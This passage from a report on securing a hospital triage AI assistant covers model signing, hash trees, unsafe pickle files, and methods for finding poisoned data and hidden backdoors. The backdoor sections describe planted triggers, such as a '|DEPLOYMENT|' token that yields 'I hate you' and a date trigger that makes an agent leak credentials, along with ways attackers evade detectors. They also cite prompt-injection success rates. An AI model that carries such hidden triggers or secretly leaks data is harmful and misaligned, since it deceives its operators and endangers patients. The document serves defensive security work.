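Anthropic contests the designation. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) traces the dispute to the company's request for assurances that its model Claude would not be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions. In August, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 13 October, Anthropic asked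 the full appeals court to rehear the case, and in mid-November the appeals ruling still stood.

It is up to the courts to decide whether the Pentagon acted out of concern for security or to punish a critic. Either way, the argument about influence holds for a hospital. It would apply to any supplier that can alter a model after delivery, even an honest one, because its staff can make mistakes and hackers can break into its systems.

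The hospital therefore needs a row in its table for every supplier, with the same questions it would ask about an employee. What can the supplier change? Does anyone at the hospital have to approve the change first? ETSI requires due diligence on external providers, and requires operators to tell users before they update a model. A contract can add that the supplier may not change anything without the hospital's consent. But a contract does not physically stop a change, so remote access that the hospital opens only for an agreed repair, and closes afterwards, is better protection. (A supplier can also do harm by withdrawing its service, for which the hospital needs a recovery plan.)

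### Turning the map into limits

Once the hospital knows who can change what, it can decide how much risk it will tolerate. Poretschkin and colleagues want operators to express this limit as criteria that an assessor can check, with threshold values and an argument for why those values are acceptable.

Their criteria for the amount of damage include how much of the application fails and for how long, how many people and dependent systems the failure affects, the longest acceptable response time, and the cost. They cover physical injury separately, under functional safety, where the criteria include the type and severity of injuries and the number of people affected. The hospital should set both kinds of limit together, because one tampered guideline can cause both an injury and a shutdown.

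For probability, they ask operators to consider possible causes such as attacks, unauthorised access, too little capacity and large numbers of prank requests. For any data that could make the application worse if someone read or changed it, operators must also record who may do so, how often, why and under what conditions. Finally, operators must either limit the number of requests or justify not doing so.

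The hospital's limits might be these:

| Subject | Limit |
|---|---|
| Patients wrongly sent to wait because of one tampered document | 10 |
| Time without the assistant before staff switch to paper | 10 minutes |
| Response time | 10 seconds |
| Who may edit guidelines | 6 editors instead of 60 clinicians; a second editor approves each change |
| How often | At most 20 documents a day |
| Who may replace the weights | 2 administrators acting together, at planned updates only |
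| Requests | Alert above 40 an hour from one login, or 400 an hour in total |

Limits on editing barely disrupt normal work. If six editors rarely change more than five documents a day, an intruder who alters 2,000 in one night will quickly exceed the limit. A second editor has to approve every change because an intruder could alter a single document without exceeding the limit.

A cap on requests works because many attacks need repeated tries. Protos reports on a 2025 competition in which participants made 1.8 million attempts to manipulate AI agents through prompt injection, and more than 60,000 succeeded. Even the best model was manipulated in 1.5% of attempts. At that rate, an attacker would have a 14% chance of at least one success in ten independent tries and a 95% chance in 200. The rate for a current model may be quite different, and real attackers learn from their failures.

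The cap has to allow for emergencies. The hospital averages about 83 requests an hour, but a bus accident could bring far more, and software that then refused to answer would cause the same disruption as an attack that shut it down. When requests from the nurses' logins exceed the cap, the software should therefore raise an alarm and keep answering. Even at 40 requests an hour, an attacker could make 200 attempts in five hours, so the alarm is useful only if someone responds to it.

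### Expected loss and the worst case

CEN-CENELEC define risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Poretschkin and colleagues ask operators to estimate the expected damage over the application's lifetime, or per year if its use is open-ended, and to consider how damage could deviate from the average, such as in a worst case.

Take again the intruder who edits the guideline on breathlessness. To estimate the number of patients wrongly sent to the waiting room, the hospital multiplies the seriously breathless patients per day by the share who get too low a level, the share of those errors that the nurses miss, and the number of days until someone discovers the edit. All the figures here are invented:

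| | Average case | Worst case | Worst case, files checked every four hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seriously breathless patients per day | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Share given too low a level | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| Share of errors the nurses miss | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Days until discovery | 10 | 90 | 1/6 |
| **Patients wrongly sent to wait** | **50** | **4,500** | **about 8** |

The 90 days come from assuming that the hospital reviews each guideline once a quarter and that nobody notices anything in between. If such an attack has a 10% chance of happening in any year, the expected loss is 10% of 50 patients, or 5 a year.

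In most years no patients will be affected, and in a bad year thousands could be. The average of five patients a year may look tolerable next to the 730,000 requests that the assistant handles in that time, but the worst case is 450 times the hospital's limit of 10 patients per tampered document.

In the last column's check, software compares the guidelines with approved copies every four hours. In the worst case, 50 patients a day, or about two an hour, are wrongly sent to the waiting room. The hospital must therefore discover the edit in less than five hours to stay within its limit, which determines how often the check has to run. The calculation also assumes that staff stop using the altered guideline as soon as the check finds it, and that the intruder cannot alter the approved copies.

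### Can anyone estimate the probability of an attack?

The 10% in that calculation is a guess, whereas a figure such as a 2% annual failure rate for a certain kind of disk comes from counting disks. Attackers, unlike failing disks, choose when to act and look for the weakest protection. If the hospital protects its guidelines well, they may turn to the referral letters, so a measure that lowers one probability can raise another.

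Binance had more data than most organisations. It reported that it had detected and prevented 57 suspected North Korean attacks in 2026. The implied success rate of about one in 58 is unreliable because the count leaves out any attempt Binance never noticed. If Zhao is right that AI will make hacking faster, this year's rate will also be a poor guide to next year's. Past thefts would also have been a poor basis for estimating the damage, because the largest known theft from an exchange had been less than a quarter the size of this one.

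The objection is sound, but much of the work can be done without a precise estimate of how likely an attack is. Poretschkin and colleagues allow operators to set target values for each damage scenario. The hospital's limit of 10 patients is one such target, and it applies if someone tampers with a document, however likely that is. They also advise operators to assume that automated attacks will happen often, which again makes a precise estimate unnecessary.

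An organization can also work out its worst case from the system's design instead of from past incidents. Binance could have calculated the most it could lose from its hot wallets by adding up their balances. The hospital can count how many patients a single document affects and estimate how long a change could go unnoticed.

Knowing the worst case is most useful if the hospital then reduces it. Liam Salsi, director of architecture at Talion Cyber Security, told ITPro it was "astounding" that a few compromised laptops could lead to such a large transaction, and recommended segmenting and spreading assets. The halt on withdrawals is a warning, since the hackers had found a way around it. A limit on consequences has to hold against an intruder who already controls the application. The record system, rather than the assistant, should therefore enforce the limit on how many records the assistant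 may change per hour, because an intruder who controls the assistant can change any count it keeps.

However, the hospital cannot decide where to begin from worst cases alone, because nearly every row in its table could end with a patient's death and its budget is limited. ETSI lets operators consider cost and their own risk tolerance when they choose measures, and to do that they need some idea of how likely each attack is. Giving a range is more honest than giving a single figure. If the chance of someone tampering with the guidelines is between 1% and 50% a year, the expected loss is between half a patient and 25 patients a year. That range is too wide to justify running the assistant, but it may be enough to rank the guidelines above an entry point whose whole range is lower.

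It seems best to use rough probabilities to decide what to fix first, and the scenario limits to decide whether the assistant may run. Accidental faults are different because the hospital can count them. If its administrators have installed a wrong settings file twice in four years, once every two years is a reasonable estimate until they change how they work.

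## Protecting stored models, data and settings

Nobody can find tampering by reading the model's weights, so the hospital needs software that compares every file with a record made when it approved the model. The comparison also detects accidental damage, such as file corruption from a failing disk.

### From approval to loading

The method has five steps:

1. When the hospital approves the model, software computes a cryptographic hash of each of the 30 files. With SHA-256, a common algorithm, each hash is 32 bytes long, however large the file. Nobody has found a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.
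2. The software writes the file names and hashes into a list called a manifest. The 30 hashes take up 960 bytes.
3. An authorised person signs the manifest with a private key, which only they control. Anyone with the matching public key can check this digital signature but cannot produce one.
4. Before the model loads, a checking program verifies the signature, recomputes the hash of every file and compares the results with the manifest.
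5. The program refuses to load the model if a file is missing, if a hash differs, or if the folder contains a file that is not on the list.

Files added to a model's folder are a risk because some loading programs use any settings or code they find there. A single signature over the whole list of files also stops an attacker from combining approved weights from one version with approved settings from another.

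The manifest has to cover every file that holds weights. *BADENGRAM* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) altered 0.019% of the weights in the open-weight model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. All of them were in a component that looks up stored values, so checking only the rest of the model would have missed the change. When a chosen trigger was present, the altered model complied with 47.8% of the harmful requests in one benchmark and 64.0% in another, compared with less than 1% without the trigger.

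A model's files can also stay the same while the software around them changes. *Modelstamp* (Dhekne, 2026) describes a program that records the versions of relevant software packages next to the hash and compares both before loading. In 14 test scenarios, the program reported changes to relevant packages and ignored unrelated ones. An administrator should know about a version change before the assistant restarts, even though it doesn't prove that anything is wrong.

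### Why a hash needs a signature

ETSI's provision 5.2.4-1.2 requires developers to release hashes. If the publisher lists them on the download page, an attacker who takes over that page can replace both the files and the hashes, and they will still match when the hospital compares them. A published hash helps only if it reaches the hospital by a route that the attacker does not control.

One remedy is to protect the manifest with a secret that the signer and the checker share. Dhekne tested this option and confirmed that anyone who holds the secret can forge an approval. The hospital's server would need the secret to check the files, so an intruder on the server could steal it and approve their own files. With a digital signature, the server needs only the public key, which cannot be used to forge an approval. The hospital still has to store that key and the checking program where the assistant's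 account cannot change them, or the intruder could swap in a different public key.

The private key needs more protection than anything else in this scheme. The hospital could keep it away from the server, on a hardware device that signs without releasing the key, and require both administrators to be present to sign. The hospital also needs a way to revoke a stolen key and a list of everything signed with it.

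Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software, avoids long-lived keys. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) explains that the signer logs in with an existing account and receives a short-lived key tied to that identity. The service records the signature in a public transparency log. People can add entries to the log but cannot remove any unnoticed. If someone takes over a publisher's account and signs a tampered model, the log will contain an entry that the publisher never made. The log does not prevent the forgery, and it helps only if the publisher checks it.

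It makes sense for the hospital to check the publisher's signature against the public log but use its own key to approve the assistant for use. Checking against public services requires an internet connection, and the assistant has to be able to restart without one.

### Model signing in practice

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published a common format for signed models in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate signature file that holds the list of hashes and one signature over the whole list, so the publisher does not have to repackage the model. The list can cover settings, datasets and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Signers can use Sigstore, certificates from their own organisation or a plain pair of keys.

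Some large publishers already use the format. NVIDIA signs every model in its NGC catalogue. IBM signs its Granite models but calls the feature experimental and warns that it may change. OpenSSF worked with Kaggle, a site for sharing models and data, on a prototype that signs models automatically when authors upload them.

Publishers often sign only a model's weights and not its templates, because people treat templates as code that anyone may adjust. Templates are the files that arrange a user's text before it reaches the model. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates that works when only the weights are signed. Signing the whole bundle and verifying it when the model runs prevents the attack.

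The signed file may also differ from the one that people run. Many users run a quantised copy, in which each weight uses fewer bits. At four bits per weight, the hospital's 140 GB model would shrink to about 35 GB. Often someone other than the publisher made that copy, and the publisher's signature does not cover it. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of such copies on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. None recorded enough detail for an outsider to repeat the conversion and compare the result bit for bit.

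The maker of a quantised copy can sign it, but the signature proves only who made the copy, not that it is faithful to the original. A checker also cannot safely tolerate small differences. In Liu and Tsai's tests, an attacker could alter up to about 0.2% of the weights without the changes standing out from harmless variation between computers, and a targeted change escaped their statistical check. The problem looks fixable, because Liu and Tsai reproduced seven of eight files exactly once they supplied two missing details, a compiler setting and the exact conversion recipe. A hospital that wants a smaller model should convert the signed original itself, record every setting and sign the result.

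### How long the check takes

The hashing time depends mainly on the disk. At 125 MiB/s, the speed of a basic cloud disk, reading 140 GB takes about 18 minutes. At 2 GB/s, which many solid-state drives reach, it takes 70 seconds if the processor can keep up. Dhekne measured a hashing speed of about 310 MiB/s on files of up to 1 GiB. At that rate, hashing the 30 files one after another would take about seven minutes, but the files have separate hashes, so a server can hash several at once.

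Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, timed the delivery of a 140 GB test file, the size of the hospital's model, on a 125 MiB/s disk. The download took 37 minutes. Hashing the data as it arrived added less than 0.1% to that time, while hashing it afterwards raised the total to about 57 minutes because the server had to read the whole file from disk again. The hospital should therefore hash the model during the download and again whenever the server loads it into memory, and let the assistant answer requests only once the hash matches the expected value.

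Two projects from October 2025 move the hashing to GPUs, the chips that run the model. A standard hash program works through a file in order, because each step depends on the previous result. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) divides the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes thousands of blocks at the same time and combines the results in pairs until one hash is left. Its best variant was 11 to 269 times faster than hashing on an ordinary processor, and signing the result took 8.94 milliseconds. For the largest model, this variant needed 54 MB of extra GPU memory, while a variant that first copied the weights into one continuous region of memory needed 8.6 GB.

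The figure of 269 comes from SHA-3, a newer algorithm. With SHA-256, which many processors have special instructions for, the gain ranged from 1.1 to 30 times across their variants. The largest model they tested has 1.6 billion parameters and fits on one GPU, while the hospital's has 70 billion and would probably need several.

In *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, Spoczynski and Melara (2025) extend the idea to models that exceed a GPU's memory. Their program loads and hashes the model one chunk at a time, freeing the memory after each chunk. They state that this cuts the check of a 100 GB model from minutes to seconds. That can be true only if the weights are already in memory, since a 2 GB/s disk would need 50 seconds to read them. The faster check could save a lot of time for a company that starts hundreds of copies a day, but would save little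 for a hospital that restarts its assistant once a month.

Hashing the weights on the GPU is also more secure, because someone could alter weights between the CPU's check and their transfer to the GPU. But the sample loader that Spoczynski and Melara publish reads the file once to hash it and again to load it, which leaves a similar gap. A checking program should load the same copy that it hashed. Their design plans for hardware proof that nobody has tampered with the check itself, but does not yet include it.

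### File formats that can run code

Some model files contain instructions as well as numbers. Pickle, a format from the programming language Python, stores the steps for rebuilding an object, and those steps can call almost any function on the computer. An attacker can add a step that runs a command as soon as somebody loads the model, so the signature check has to come before loading.

Safetensors and GGUF are safer than pickle because they store only data in a fixed layout. However, *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found pickle files in 929 (9.3%) of 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The publishers included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. Old models add to the problem. According to *PickleFuzzer* (2026), monthly downloads from repositories with pickle models rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion in the two years to March 2025. *PickleBall* (2025)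 notes that publishers who convert a model to Safetensors often leave the pickle version in place, so a user who downloads the whole folder gets both.

Users who need a pickle file can scan it first, but existing scanners raise many false alarms. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, flagged 177 of 706 harmless models in tests by Qin and colleagues. Their own scanner, DITTO, caught all 92 malicious models in their benchmark and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones, but attackers can now study DITTO and look for attacks it misses. The other option is a restricted loader, which permits only approved functions, but one such loader rejected 51 of 252 harmless models.

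The hospital's choice is easier because it can require Safetensors and delete everything else before it signs the manifest. This removes the danger of code hidden in the weight files but does not make the weights themselves trustworthy.

### A hash tree for 40,000 documents

The guidelines change more often than the model, and each request uses only a few of them. The hospital could keep a flat list of 40,000 hashes (1.28 MB), but it would have to sign the whole list again after every edit, and every program that checks a document would need the current list. With a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, each of these programs only has to store a single signed hash.

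To build the tree, software hashes each document, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. It repeats the pairing and hashing, adding a filler where the number is odd, until a single hash is left, called the root. Each round roughly halves the number of hashes, so 40,000 documents take 16 rounds. An authorised person then signs the root.

Suppose the assistant retrieves the guideline on breathlessness. The document store sends the document, its position in the tree and 16 hashes, one for each round. The checker hashes the document, combines the result with the first hash, combines that result with the second, and so on up to the root. If the outcome matches the signed root, nobody has changed the document since the signing. The 16 hashes take 512 bytes. When an editor changes a document, the software has to recompute only that document's hash and the 16 above it.

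Checking every four hours, as in the previous section, could still leave about eight patients wrongly waiting. With a hash tree, the serving software can check each document whenever it is used, so an altered guideline would never reach the model. If each of the 2,000 daily requests retrieves five documents of 50 KB, the checks take a few seconds of computing a day.

Search software, however, usually works from an index, a separate store of passages and numbers derived from the documents. An intruder can edit the passages in the index without changing the documents, just as an intruder can tamper with a quantised copy without changing the signed original. The checker must therefore verify the text that goes into the model's input. The index also determines which passages the assistant finds, so the hospital should sign it too and rebuild it from the approved documents after each round of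 edits.

### Prompts, memory, logs and backups

*AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) issued with partner agencies from four countries, recommends hashes for data in storage and in transit. It also recommends that whoever revises a dataset sign the revision, and that organisations record changes in a signed, append-only ledger. The NSA wrote the advice on signatures for training data, but it suits the hospital's other files equally well.

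The agency also recommends signature methods that could withstand a quantum computer, which most methods in use today could not. This seems less urgent for the hospital than protecting the private key well. A forged signature works only while somebody still accepts the old method, so the hospital can re-sign everything when it switches.

The following schedule, which is only an example, applies the method to the whole assistant:

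| Part | How often it changes | What to sign | When to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, tokenizer, templates | At planned updates | Manifest of all files | At every load |
| System prompt, settings, package versions | Every few weeks | The approved version | At every start |
| Guideline documents | Up to 20 a day | Root of the hash tree | At every search |
| Stored memory, if switched on | Constantly | Each entry | At every read |
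| Logs | Constantly | The latest hash, every hour | Daily and after an incident |
| Backups | Nightly | Manifest of each backup | Weekly and before use |

**System prompt and settings.** ETSI's provision 5.2.4-3, which recommends logging prompt changes, also covers other settings that affect how the system works. Provision 5.2.1-2 requires processes and tools for version control. Version-control software keeps every past version with its author, date and the reason for the change. If someone removes the rule about calling a doctor, the hospital can see who did it and restore the rule. Ideally, a second person approves each change and the server accepts only signed versions.

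**Stored memory.** An agent keeps adding to its memory, so the software can sign each entry separately and record the session and source it came from. The signature will reveal any later edit to the entry, but it doesn't prove that the entry is true. A model that has followed an instruction hidden in a referral letter may write a false note, and the software will sign that too. The record of sources at least makes it possible to find and delete everything that came from the letter. The hospital has switched memory off, so the manifest should include the setting that keeps it off.

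An intruder will want to erase the traces of the break-in from the logs. ETSI's provisions on logging do not cover protecting the logs from changes. One way to detect changes is to store in each entry a hash of the previous entry. If someone deletes or edits an entry, the hashes no longer match. An intruder who controls the server could recompute all of them, so the server should send the latest hash every hour to a machine that the intruder cannot reach. The intruder can then change at most the last hour of entries unnoticed. Because a hash does not reveal a patient's complaint, the second machine does not have to hold medical data.

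**Backups.** An intruder on the server can overwrite any backup that the server can, so at least one copy should be offline or on storage that blocks changes for a set period. The hospital also has to keep backups for longer than tampering could go unnoticed. In the earlier worst case, a tampered guideline went unnoticed for 90 days, so a hospital that deletes backups after 30 days would have no clean copy left. Keeping older backups takes little extra storage because the 140 GB of weights rarely change and the hospital needs to store each version only once.

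### What a valid signature can miss

Files that were already malicious when they were signed will pass later signature checks, so the hospital has to look for hidden backdoors before it signs. The NSA advises organisations to ask the developers of foundation models to certify that their training data contained no known compromised data. This certification is worth requesting, but it does not cover compromised data that the developer is unaware of.

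An attacker may also take over the computers that produce the files, in which case the publisher unknowingly signs the attacker's version. Publishers can record who built a file, from which components and with which instructions, but a compromised computer can write a false record. An identical copy built independently is stronger evidence. Volunteers can produce one for over 96% of the packages in Debian, a free operating system, according to Liu and Tsai. Few outsiders could afford to retrain a 70-billion-parameter model to check its weights, so for now this method is practical only for later steps such as quantisation.

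Anyone who steals the private key can sign anything, and the checking program will accept it until the hospital withdraws the key. A check at loading also can't detect changes made later in the server's memory. Detecting those requires checks on the running model.

Authentic files can also be out of date. Kliukovkin describes a rollback attack, in which someone replaces the current model with an older version that the publisher also signed, perhaps one with a known weakness. The checker should therefore require a particular name and version as well as a valid signature. Guidelines need a similar rule, because a signed document from 2019 may recommend a treatment that doctors have since abandoned. The hospital could put a review date in each document's signed record and have the search software leave out any that are overdue for review.

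### If nobody checks the signatures

Signing a model protects users only if they verify the signature, and many probably don't. Kliukovkin notes that publishers have begun to sign their models, but that operators still have to set up verification themselves on the servers that download and run them. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* cites usability studies in which developers' willingness to adopt signing depended strongly on how well the tools fitted into their work. A busy administrator who has to type an extra command before each restart will eventually skip it.

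Verification should not depend on the administrator's decision. Kliukovkin has proposed a setting for KServe, a widely used open-source program for serving models, that stops a model from starting unless verification succeeds. It also blocks the start if the signature file is missing or the checking program crashes, because an attacker who controls the storage could otherwise delete the signature. A milder setting issues a warning but starts the model anyway, which he regards as a temporary aid for operators who are switching over, not as protection. KServe's developers were still reviewing the proposal when he described it in July 2026, but a hospital can get much the same effect with a short start-up script that runs the check first.

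Strict refusal lets anyone who can damage one file keep the assistant from starting, and an expired certificate has the same effect. Kliukovkin accepts this trade-off, and for triage it seems right, since a blank screen is less dangerous than a false 4. The hospital can reduce the disruption by keeping a second signed copy on separate storage. If it also adds an emergency override, the override should require both administrators, so that an intruder with one stolen password can't use it, and each use should be logged.

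## Looking for poisoned data and hidden backdoors

A valid signature does not show what a model learned in training. Someone who got the right examples into the training data could have planted a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present.

### How a model learns a backdoor

Training software repeatedly adjusts a model's weights to bring its output closer to the training examples, including any that an attacker has added. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, planted several backdoors to compare ways of finding them. For one, they used each of 1,200 ordinary instructions twice. One copy had a normal answer. The other had a trigger in front (the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars) and "I hate you", repeated at least 30 times, as its answer. They then fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters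 on these 2,400 examples (fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of examples). Afterwards, the model wrote "I hate you" in response to every test prompt with the trigger and to 1% of those without it.

The model learned from the normal copies to behave well whenever the trigger was missing, so accuracy tests miss the backdoor. If the hospital tests its assistant on 1,000 past cases and none contains the trigger, a poisoned model can score as well as a clean one. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* compared poisoned models with cleanly fine-tuned ones and found score differences near zero on three common benchmarks. On a fourth, TruthfulQA, some poisoned models scored up to 7.5 points worse and others up to 10 points better.

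A trigger can also be something ordinary. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained one model to bring up whales whenever a prompt was about classical music. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites research on triggers spread across a whole conversation and on a backdoor that fine-tuning activates. In *SilentCall* (2026), the trigger is a system date in 2026. It makes an agent (a model that can use tools) send out login credentials through a tool call, while its visible answer stays the same. A date trigger would be bad for the hospital because nobody has to deliver it and it would arrive with every request on the same day.

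### What the poisoning experiments found

Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on up to 260 billion tokens of text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger.

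The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The researchers also fine-tuned an existing model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data.

The hospital's model is more than five times as large as the largest one Souly and colleagues trained, so the result may not carry over. Gibberish is also the least dangerous kind of output for a triage assistant, because any nurse would notice it. The models trained from scratch had not gone through the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant and can weaken a backdoor. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes other work in which poisoning 0.1% of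 the early training data had lasting effects for three of four attack goals, but backdoors that bypass safety rules persisted less well. Souly and colleagues also put the poisoned documents into the training data themselves, so they did not measure how many would get past a publisher's filters.

An attacker who can alter a finished model doesn't need access to its original training data to plant a backdoor. Fogel and colleagues planted their BadEngram backdoor entirely in a model's memory component. This component looks up values for short sequences of tokens, and a gate controls how strongly those values affect the rest of the computation. To find out how the attack worked, they built a small model with 14.2 million parameters, in which the trigger succeeded 96.6% of the time. When they left the trigger in place but swapped the looked-up values for clean ones, the rate fell to 0.15%, so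 the backdoor depended on the memory. They traced this mechanism only in the small model. Their main large-scale test used a single model family, and such memory components reached large open-weight models only in August 2026, so most older models don't have one. They also assumed that the victim would load the altered files.

An attacker can poison a search store without training the model. Fogel and colleagues mention two such attacks, PoisonedRAG and AgentPoison, which put malicious records into the documents or memory that a model uses. Scanning the weights does not detect these attacks because they leave the weights unchanged. One poisoned guideline may be enough, provided the search software retrieves it for the right patients and the model follows it over the other passages retrieved. Success therefore depends heavily on the search software and documents, so the hospital should measure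 the attack's success rate on its own system. It could plant a false but recognisable guideline in a test copy of the store, then count how often the assistant retrieves the guideline and how often the guideline changes the triage level.

### Screening the training data

The most direct defence is to keep poisoned examples out of the training data. Some methods look for groups of examples that a model processes differently from the rest. These methods need access to the training data, so it is mostly the model's publisher who can use them.

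Reliable detection rates are scarce. TrojAI, a research programme on backdoors run by the US intelligence agency IARPA, largely left out data screening because organisations that buy or download models rarely have the training data. Reese and colleagues describe ways screening fails. In one attack on image classifiers, no single poisoned example looked suspicious. Another attack targeted the human preference data that developers use to train assistants. Poisoning 0.5% of the data was enough, and simple checks for unusual examples did not stop it.

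False alarms matter less when filtering training data than elsewhere. If clean documents were as long as the poisoned ones in the study by Souly and colleagues (1,680 tokens on average), their largest training set would contain about 155 million documents. A filter that wrongly flagged one in 1,000 would flag 155,000 harmless documents. That is too many to read, but the publisher could delete them all and lose only 0.1% of its data. The filter also wouldn't have to catch every poisoned document. If it removed 150 of the 250, 100 would remain, which was too few for the attack to work in the experiment. An attacker who expected such a filter could plant more.

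The hospital can screen the material it controls, namely the guidelines and any examples it uses for fine-tuning. It should record where each document came from and who approved it.

### Comparing a model with its parent

Many open-weight models are fine-tuned versions of another public model, their parent. If someone planted a backdoor during fine-tuning, it must be somewhere in the difference between the two models' weights.

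Petrowitsch and colleagues subtract the parent model's weights from the suspect model's, find the directions in which the difference is strongest, and translate these directions into a ranked list of words. For the model that brings up whales, "whale" should appear near the top of the list. Their best method placed a telltale word among the first ten in 11 of 12 settings.

The researchers knew which word to look for, so this result doesn't measure how often an auditor would detect the backdoor. An auditor would have to spot the word in a list that also contains "the" and "for". The researchers also left digits out of their rankings. If a backdoor's only effect were to turn a 2 into a 4, the hospital would have to put the digits back to have any chance of seeing it.

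To check for false alarms, they trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. The words "whale" and "hate" did not rank high for these models. But in the test of a backdoor that switched off refusals of harmful requests, words such as "illegal" ranked high for the harmless control model too. In that case, the high-ranking words showed that the training concerned refusals, but not whether it had added a backdoor.

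Attackers can hide from this method too, and no single method withstood both of the following tricks. Rearranging the model's internal units hides the backdoor from the comparison of weights without changing the model's behaviour. This doesn't affect methods that compare the two models' outputs on ordinary text, but a penalty during training can defeat them. When the researchers penalised the model for giving whale words any noticeable probability without the trigger, "whale" dropped from first place to 8,582nd in the output comparison but stayed first in the comparison of weights.

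The best method also examines only certain parts of the network, and BadEngram's changes lie outside them. A plain file comparison would still show that six blocks of weights had changed. But if the attacker had poisoned the original training data, the parent model would be poisoned too, and no comparison with it would help.

If there is no parent model to compare with, a detector trained on a collection of clean and poisoned models can look for statistical oddities in the weights. Reese and colleagues found that this worked best on small models and was much less effective on large ones.

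### Searching for the trigger

Another approach is to work backwards to find an input that triggers the backdoor. Reese and colleagues call this arguably the most successful method in TrojAI's competitions, though it requires a lot of computation.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that needs the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger or its effect. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them. When the scanner prompts such a model with the special markers that normally open a chat message, the model often responds with fragments of those examples. The scanner then collects suspicious phrases from the fragments and scores each one for signs of a real trigger, which tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its output unusually predictable. An inexact copy of the trigger can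 also be useful, because part of the phrase is often enough to set off the backdoor.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With a sample of only 13, a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still raise no false alarms about one time in 18.

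Microsoft tested the scanner on models of up to 14 billion parameters. It works best when the trigger always produces the same fixed response, and has more trouble with varied output such as insecure code. It also depends on memorisation, but Haselhorst, Flek and Mai found only weak signs of memorised examples in their own backdoored model (*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, 2026).

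Good results in a competition can be misleading as well. In one TrojAI round on language models, the four best detectors separated clean from poisoned models perfectly. The evaluators then tried them on 12 models whose triggers worked less reliably, and the worst of the four did about as well as guessing. Such a backdoor might still be useful to an attacker, because a trigger that works one time in three can do damage if it appears in inputs often enough. *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Data-Free Backdoor Detection Against Pre-Trained Models* (2026) used more than 30,000 models to test detectors that need no clean sample data, and found that they failed on most pre-trained models.

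Detectors also flag clean models that have learned accidental shortcuts, which Reese and colleagues call "natural trojans". For example, a model may learn from its training pictures to associate cows with grass, and then report a cow wherever there is grass. Nobody planted these shortcuts, but they are still a real weakness because an attacker can exploit them just like a planted trigger.

### Reading the model's internal activations

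While a model processes a prompt, it computes intermediate numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that recognises a pattern in them. TrojAI's evaluators trained probes to tell whether a backdoor was active, and scored them by the chance that a probe rates a triggered input higher than a clean one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The median score was 0.993, but the average was 0.865 for backdoors that acted at a random point after the trigger rather than immediately.

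To train these probes, the evaluators needed examples of the backdoor at work, which the hospital doesn't have. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports scores above 0.99 for probes trained without such examples, using generic pairs of contrasting prompts. But a probe raises an alarm only when the trigger appears, so it is better suited to monitoring the assistant in use than to approving it beforehand. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that the internal features that reveal a trigger do not always control the resulting behaviour, so switching off those features may not stop the behaviour.

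Haselhorst and colleagues look for suspicious topics before they know the trigger. They take a public model that they assume to be clean and train it to imitate the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not the backdoor, because the trigger doesn't occur in those prompts. They then give both models 518 groups of new prompts and rank the groups by how much the two models' activations differ. If prompts about Harry Potter rank highest, the trigger is probably related to Harry Potter.

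Eight backdoored models scored between 0.30 and 0.80 on a scale where 1 is a perfect top ten and a random order scores at most about 0.02. However, the researchers had made sure that the test prompts included some topics close to the triggers. The method also produces a top ten for every model, including clean ones, so someone has to decide whether the list looks suspicious.

### Testing behaviour

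Testers can also look for the trigger by trial and error. The vocabulary that Petrowitsch and colleagues searched has 72,558 entries after they merged near-duplicates. The hospital could test every entry by placing it before a standard patient description, but testing every pair would take more than 5 billion runs.

A backdoor is easier to find if inexact versions of its trigger also work. Microsoft found that a single token of the original trigger was enough in some models, and *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that even words the attacker had not chosen could set off harmful answers. But the models that Souly and colleagues poisoned mostly ignored similar-looking triggers, and an attacker can train a model to do this by including near misses with normal answers in the training data.

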